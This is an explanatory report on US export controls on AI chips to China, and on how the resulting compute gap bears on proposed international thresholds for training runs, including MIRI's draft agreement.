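# US chip export controls and China's interest in an international compute threshold

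## What is an international threshold on AI training compute?

Developers train a large AI model by running one very long calculation on thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the size of that calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. An international threshold on training compute would be a number of FLOP that governments agree on. Developers in member states would be barred from training a model with more compute than that, or would need permission to do so. No such treaty is in force. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several, and the most detailed starts with the United States and China, the two countries that lead the field.

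The United States bans or requires licenses for the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the memory they need and the machines that make them. The two countries are therefore not equally able to reach a limit set in FLOP. A low limit would constrain both, but a high enough one would constrain only the United States, and China would give up nothing by signing. Whether China would want a given threshold, and whether it would demand an end to the chip controls as one of its conditions, depends first on how many chips it takes to reach that threshold.

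The main reason to count the operations used in training is that nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, argues in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips, and it roughly tracks capability. But better data and better algorithms yield a stronger model from the same FLOP, and MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach today would take about 10^24 in two years, so a fixed threshold would allow stronger models every year unless it were lowered.

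### Counting the operations

For language models the standard estimate is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues explained the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For each token it reads, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction. This takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, which brings the total to about six.

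The European Commission (2025) gives companies the same formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, with worked examples. In one, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP (6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12). A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters on each token. The formula counts only these active parameters, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. A very large sparse model can therefore stay under a threshold that a smaller dense one would cross.

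### From operations to chips

The other way to count training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, each chip's peak speed, and utilisation, which is the share of that peak the run achieves. The H100, the Nvidia chip that most policy work uses as its reference, has a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation it performs about 396 trillion. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so one H100 contributes about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs roughly 290 of them. For runs of the same length, the number of chips needed grows in proportion to the compute.

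| Training compute | H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation | At 20% | At 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 590 | 210 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 5,900 | 2,100 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 59,000 | 21,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 590,000 | 210,000 |

The 40% figure is an assumption, and real runs have come in both above and below it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on H100s, in small runs. The developers of Beam, using Nvidia's newer B300, got 21% while the run was steady and 18% including slow restarts. The chip counts could therefore be off by a factor of two, but this matters less because the proposed thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand.

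A developer can also make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. A 10^24 FLOP run that takes ten days on 2,900 H100s would take almost three years on 29.

### Limits on training runs and limits on hardware

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. For training compute, a strict threshold forbids runs above the value, a licensing threshold allows them once an authority approves, and a reporting threshold only requires the developer to report them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, sets out the reference points in existing law. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, above which developers must notify the Commission and meet extra safety obligations. US rules use 10^26 FLOP, first in an executive order that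 lapsed in January 2025 and now in California's SB 53.

Neither threshold prohibits a training run. These laws also lack an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. A government may be able to accept that for its own companies but could hardly accept it for a rival's, so the international proposals devote a lot of space to inspection.

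*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which give a numerical threshold. MIRI's draft would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both require a licence for runs from 10^25 FLOP and forbid only those above 10^27.

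Chip controls, by contrast, measure how fast a chip or a stock of chips can calculate, regardless of how they are used. The usual measure is total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its score is 15,840. Because such figures are hard to picture, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing power.

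An export control can leave a country with fewer or slower chips, but it doesn't limit the size of a training run, because a developer can pool the chips it has or train for longer. Under a training threshold, a developer may own a million chips and keep them all busy, as long as no single run exceeds the threshold. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included both a chip cap and a training compute figure. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the rule would have capped most countries at 49,901 H100-equivalents each through 2027, to keep them a generation behind a frontier that it put at 10^26 FLOP. The cap was poorly matched to that aim, because a country that put its whole allowance into one run at 40% utilisation would have passed 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

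### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the most complete proposal, a treaty text of fifteen articles. Scher and colleagues, who belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to do it safely. The team members think that could take decades.

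The proposal would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also forbid using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, because the weights of many strong models are public and nobody can recall them.

A developer would need permission for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could legally use only training methods on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body could pause a run that worried it. MIRI chose 10^22 so that hobbyists would not exceed the threshold by accident, but the range still includes some small models. The eight small models in the European Commission's examples, the largest of which has 3.8 billion parameters, each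 took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A start-up in either country would therefore need written approval from the other country's inspectors even to train a model that fits on a laptop.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions, including changes to the thresholds, so neither country could permanently change them over the other's objection. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval.

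Enforcement is harder, especially with a ban set this low. Citing a single analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites can reliably find at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That many H100s would perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, 34 times what the draft allows. A developer could therefore break the ban at a site too small for satellites to find reliably.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues begin with the chips. Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities. The technical body would then track each new chip from the factory to such a facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that a training run on an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming fast 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, or five years on the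 table's assumptions. MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters that small.

The trade rules in Article VI bear most directly on the American chip controls. Sales of AI chips between members would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to anyone else a presumption of denial. Export controls would continue against states that had not joined. As a member, China could in principle buy chips as long as it used them under monitoring. Scher and colleagues count this access as an incentive to join.

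The rules for chipmaking equipment are much stricter. Any transfer, even between members, would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so Washington could veto transfers to China of machines it already withholds. The stated reason is that chips last only a few years, whereas a factory produces them for many, and a member might build up an industry and then leave the agreement. The Council could also limit the world's annual output of AI chips. For China, the draft would end the present controls on chips but leave those on equipment at America's discretion.

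Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban low, a little under the 3 × 10^24 FLOP they give for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that threshold by mid-2025. MIRI estimates that a training run of that size would cost around a million dollars. It argues for such a strict limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because algorithms would keep improving in the year or two before an agreement took effect. Models from before the agreement would stay in use, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the plan's drawbacks.

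They also accept that the political will for it does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, keeps the same thresholds but outlines a slower route. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. Later they would notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits that each could verify. In June, Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discussed when such limits should end, still treating the agreement as a future one.

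### Low, high and no threshold

In this report, a low threshold is one that would stop training runs that Chinese and American developers could both carry out. A high threshold is above the largest run that Chinese developers could carry out, so it would stop only American runs or, for now, none at all. With no threshold, developers in both countries train with as much compute as they can get, and the chip controls continue to restrain only Chinese developers.

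Whether a threshold is low or high depends on how much compute Chinese developers can use for training. A ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP is clearly low, because DeepSeek had already exceeded it in 2024. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP is high unless a Chinese developer can use the equivalent of about 290,000 H100s for a hundred days. If the US relaxed its chip controls enough, that could become possible, and the threshold would then be low without any change to the treaty.

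## What do US chip controls keep from China?

The chip controls limit which chips China can buy and make and, since November 2026, how many it can rent abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces them. According to BIS, the 2022 and 2023 rules aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and its ability to make chips "critical for military advantage".

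Most of the controls require exporters to apply for a licence rather than banning sales outright. BIS nearly always refuses a licence for products under a presumption of denial, but it may grant one, usually with conditions, for products under case-by-case review. The administration can switch a product between the two policies without a vote in Congress.

The controls also apply to goods made outside the United States. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule extends US licensing requirements to foreign-made items that depend on American technology or software.

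### Finished chips

The October 2022 rules required a licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 in total processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both criteria. Nvidia then made versions with slower connections but the same speed of AI arithmetic, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

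The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test, so a chip was controlled if its processing score was high enough. It also added a test of performance per unit of chip area, because a buyer could otherwise have combined many small chips to get the same computing power. Nvidia responded with the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it is poor for training but quite good for inference, the work of running a finished model.

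US policy on the H20 then reversed twice in four months. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received 25%.

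The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by moving such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if it scores below 21,000 and its memory speed is under a set limit. China may buy at most half as much of a product as American customers do, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing.

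| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,840 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | No licence needed until April 2025; sales under licence since that summer |
| H200 | 15,840 | Presumption of denial until January 2026; case by case since |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

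The controls on finished chips now withhold the newest generation, Blackwell, and let Washington decide how many older chips, such as the H200, to release. They no longer withhold a particular level of training capability, because the H200 computes as fast as the H100, which the 2022 rules kept from China, and has more memory. How many of these older chips China gets also depends on Beijing, which has been reluctant to let its companies buy them.

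### Memory, machines and foreign factories

If China cannot buy enough AI chips, it can try to make them. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. HBM comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, which could sell it to Chinese chipmakers until December 2024. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the rule that ended their freedom to do so. The rule created new control categories for HBM and chipmaking equipment and extended US jurisdiction to more goods made abroad.

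The main gap in the HBM rule is that it covers only memory that has not been packaged with a processor. Once packaged, the memory falls under the rules for finished chips, so every H20 or H200 that the US government licenses for export to China brings HBM with it. Chinese companies had also stockpiled HBM before the rule took effect.

The controls on chipmaking equipment began in October 2022 and aim to keep Chinese factories from producing advanced chips in volume. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories use older lithography machines, many of which they bought before the rules tightened. These can still produce fairly advanced chips, but more slowly and with more defects. The December 2024 US rule also restricts some equipment made abroad,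 but it largely exempts Japan and the Netherlands, home to the most important foreign suppliers, because they have their own controls. How well the American equipment controls work therefore depends on how strict those two governments are.

A Chinese company could also design a chip and have a foreign factory make it. In 2024 analysts found silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, inside an AI processor from Huawei, which has been on the American trade blacklist since 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required stricter checks by factories. A factory must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless BIS has approved the chip's designer. The factory can rebut the presumption with evidence about the chip, but in November 2026 BIS removed some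 of the ways to do this for chips from designers in China and other restricted places.

### Smuggling through third countries

Smugglers usually need a company outside China to order chips as if for its own data centre and then pass them on. Diverting chips this way has been illegal since the controls began, but until November 2026 exporters could ship advanced chips to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, so BIS had no applications to examine.

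The Biden administration tried to change this in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have imposed caps on chips, required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Chipmakers and allied governments objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the framework.

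Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China had needed a licence for advanced chips even if it installed them in another country. The diffusion framework had rewritten the passage containing this requirement, so after the framework's withdrawal lawyers could not be sure whether the requirement survived. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied. In the same guidance, BIS (2026) told legitimate data centre operators that they did not have to stop what they were already doing.

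Enforcement can be slow, as it was with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether the company had routed restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Commerce Department did not blacklist the company until 23 November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that the department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS.

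Even then, BIS cited only a "significant risk" of diversion in the listing and did not state that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed maintains its business was lawful. Under the listing, selling any item covered by American export rules to Megaspeed or six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand requires a licence, with a presumption of denial. The listing does not affect chips that have already reached China, and a smuggler can register a new company much faster than BIS can investigate the old one.

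### Renting chips abroad

Instead of smuggling in chips, Chinese companies could legally rent access to them abroad. A developer in Shanghai could rent time on thousands of Blackwell chips in someone else's Malaysian data centre, although no exporter could legally have sold it those chips. This was allowed because the controls applied to the movement of chips, and the chips stayed in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014.

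BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. It gives the purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent the limits on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. An executive order makes agencies use the term.)

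*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) requires a licence to ship chips if the shipper knows they are for a data centre that will give a large amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule also covers Macau and all other countries under a US arms embargo. An operator that buys chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese company also needs a licence. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule still does not treat logging in to a foreign computer as an export.

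Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines a large amount as more than 12 million in total processing performance, added up across one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation they would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's training took. Without any licence, a Chinese company could rent enough chips for a run above the 10^24 FLOP threshold of MIRI's proposed ban, but a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take almost forty times as many. A company might rent just under the limit in each of several unconnected data centres, but it would have trouble combining them for one training run, because BIS counts data centres as linked if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole.

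Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above this limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS can threaten an operator's supply of new chips, but its legal authority over chips already installed is less certain. Morrison Foerster calls some of the department's assertions about earlier deployments contestable.

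There are two important exceptions. Data centres need no licence to provide computing power for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees, because BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat. Chinese companies can also still rent capacity in data centres inside the United States, according to Stan (2026), citing Bloomberg, in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*. The rule allows this because the chips do not leave the country.

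The recommender exception may be hard to police because the same chips can rank videos and train language models, so the operator has to know what its customer is running. The exception for American data centres is a smaller gap than it looks, because the US government can end it or inspect the data centres at any time. Rhodium Group describes a scenario in which Trump deliberately directs Chinese demand to American cloud companies for this reason.

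To curb smuggling, the rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. The rule also formally repeals the diffusion framework, eighteen months after the administration decided not to enforce it.

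It is too early to know how well this will work. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary from 5 December. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run their models overseas. This is plausible because a large training run needs thousands of connected chips, while a company can spread inference over many small sites.

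### Bills in Congress

The November rule is interim. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the administration can revise or withdraw it, as it did with the diffusion framework. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said on 29 November that Washington would strengthen the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

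Congress may act first, though none of its proposals is law yet. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

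The Chip Security Act, which negotiators have also considered for the defence bill, targets chip smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March would give Commerce up to a year to require a way of checking whether anyone has diverted exported chips. The options include periodic audits at the buyer's site and software that reports a chip's location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits at predictable times would let a smuggler move the evidence first, and that the bill lets Commerce choose a different method instead of audits.

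The AI Overwatch Act would at first change little about which chips China can buy, since BIS already presumes that it will deny licences for Blackwell chips. But the president can currently reverse that policy, as he did for the H200. Under the act, he could not offer China Blackwell chips for a year and a half, even in exchange for concessions.

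## How far behind is China in computing power?

Despite the controls, Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. That is about 14% of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. The estimate adds up four kinds of supply and has a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

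| Supply | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and Epoch AI data |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales data for Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulation from press reports and indictments |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation from known data centres and tenders |

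The import figure is the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies. About half of it is H20s, and counting them in H100-equivalents understates their usefulness because the unit ignores their fast memory. The rental figure is the least certain, because cloud providers don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent worldwide, so Chinese customers could be renting well over a million without anyone outside the industry noticing.

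Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI hardware, used two methods. It added up the cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled them up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. It also multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by an estimate of what each sells. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch thinks could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

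There are two rough checks on the total. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for its known workloads and got 2.8 million too, though he concedes that both estimates could be wrong and match by coincidence. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

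The United States has much more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A total of 20 million H100-equivalents would put the US share at about 14 million at the end of 2025.

### New chips each year

These stock estimates go out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all chip designers combined had sold before then. It expects Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, to produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. If the American share holds at 72%, the United States will end 2026 with more than 30 million H100-equivalents. Adding Huawei's output to ChinaTalk's total gives China about 3.7 million, before counting smaller Chinese makers and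 new smuggling and imports.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026. The lower figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, which most developers use, and the higher one is for 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips can also do. The higher figure is probably too high because IFP assumed that Huawei's chips could not do 4-bit arithmetic, but the new Ascend 950 can.

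However, China does not face full controls. IFP calculated that unrestricted sales of the H200 would cut the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The January 2026 rule is much narrower, but IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that it could still allow exports of up to a million chips. A million H200s would add more compute than Huawei's output for the year.

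### What limits Huawei

Huawei's most pressing shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 rule, and Epoch expects the last of them to go into chips this year. CXMT, China's main memory maker, has only just begun to produce HBM in quantity. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, about 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM, and half of the total will use slower ordinary memory, which limits their uses. Epoch estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach only about 11%.

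Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, is another problem. A single defect can ruin a chip, so large chips fail much more often than small ones, and AI chips tend to be large. In an example from Epoch, a process that produces 70% good chips at the size of a phone processor would produce only 12% at 800 square millimetres, near the largest size that factories can print. For the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank each of the two processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because its manufacturer, SMIC, could not make enough good ones at the old size.

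Smaller dies made on an older process also make a chip slower. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. The Ascend 950 is roughly half as fast at arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch expects the gap to reach 17.5 times next year.

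Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 of them, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's system share connections that can become congested. The system's performance will depend on software that keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to assess it.

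That software is still weak. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Other companies have since reported more success. Zhipu has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Ascend chips, and the food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim. Training a large model on Chinese chips now seems possible, but it takes engineers away from other work.

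According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), practitioners at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July said much the same. They repeatedly put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the international leaders, and one called them "less than H100". They also said that frontier training still relied largely on Blackwell-class hardware that Chinese developers used through partners abroad.

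Practitioners' account that Chinese developers use rented chips for large training runs is more convincing than ChinaTalk's earlier doubts. ChinaTalk pointed to the delay in sending data between countries, but the delay that slows training is mostly between chips, and those sit in the same building. The November 2026 rule on remote access therefore threatens the hardware on which China's best developers train.

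### Three different gaps

A comparison of national stocks of computing power puts the United States about eight times ahead of China. This gap is the relevant one for how widely each country can use AI and for a treaty that limits chips, but it is less informative about training. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China doesn't need to match the American total, only to have one developer with enough chips in one place.

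For a treaty that limits training runs, the gap between the largest clusters matters most. In June, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 130,000 H100-equivalents and expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee to reach 1.1 million in July. Zhangbei would have been the largest AI data centre in the world in late 2024, so by this measure China is about two years behind. The largest sites have been doubling in capacity every seven months, and Meta plans a site with 3.7 million H100-equivalents for 2028. Many of China's chips are also of little use for catching up, because smugglers often sell a few hundred at a time and Nvidia will not service a cluster built from smuggled chips.

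The remaining gap is in how much computing power a developer has left for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as ChinaTalk counts in all of China. OpenAI used about half for research and training and half for its products. Chinese developers share a similar stock, and several told Graylin that the shortage leaves less for safety testing. A cap on the size of training runs would not narrow this gap.

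### The largest run China could carry out

No Chinese developer publishes its limit, but the size of the largest sites allows a rough estimate. The table gives estimates for a 100-day run in 16-bit arithmetic, assuming one developer has a whole site to itself.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, on Huawei chips (Horinger) | 81,000 | 20% | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
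| Now, at the largest known site in China (Zhangbei) | 130,000 | 40% | 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Now, renting a very large site abroad | 280,000 | 40% | 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| End of 2028, controls in force | 250,000 | 30% | 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| End of 2028, controls lifted | 1.1 million | 40% | 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP |

The first row uses the current capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images. The low utilisation reflects Huawei's software. The third row uses the April size of DayOne Nusajaya, a site in Malaysia. Epoch does not name the site's user, so the row shows only what a Chinese developer could do with such a site. The operator would now need a licence under the November rule to serve a Chinese customer on that scale.

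The fourth row is the most speculative. It depends on Huawei putting a quarter of its 2028 output into one site and on its software improving. The largest expansion that Epoch can see, at Horinger, reaches only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would give about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. In the last row, a Chinese company that can buy whatever it likes builds by the end of 2028 what SpaceX has today. Cost should not prevent this, since IFP estimates that Chinese developers could match American training clusters using H200s for about 50% more.

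Several of these assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would nearly double the totals on chips that support it, and a developer that shares its site with other customers would reach much lower totals. The estimates are still good enough to classify the thresholds as low or high. Thresholds of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP are low by a wide margin, and 10^26 is probably low too, since Chinese developers could just about exceed it on Huawei's chips. A threshold of 10^27 is high today, at least for a developer that cannot rent abroad. If the controls hold, it would stay high through 2028, but only narrowly, because the run in the fourth row would pass it after about five months. If Washington lifted the controls, 10^27 would become a low threshold within a couple of years.

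### Do the controls preserve the gap?

Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese factories cannot meet demand, so every chip America sells adds to China's total instead of replacing a Chinese one. IFP makes this case in detail. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Anthropic, which has a stake because it competes with Chinese developers, also wants tighter controls.

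Critics reply that the controls have created a protected market for Huawei. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60%, and Chinese makers have delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and Huawei can then fix the faults they find. Graylin thinks the controls impose real costs but that each tightening achieves less than the last. He also notes the critics' point that a successful workaround is permanent, while Washington can change its rules at any time.

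It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. In 2018, after American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE, Xi Jinping told scientists that China could not buy or beg for core technologies. More recently, Beijing has blocked imports of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let the company sell, including the H20. That counts against the hope that more sales would persuade China to give up on its own chips. It also counts against IFP's forecast that Chinese companies would buy H200s in large numbers. Orders for those chips began months late and were only for specific institutions and uses.

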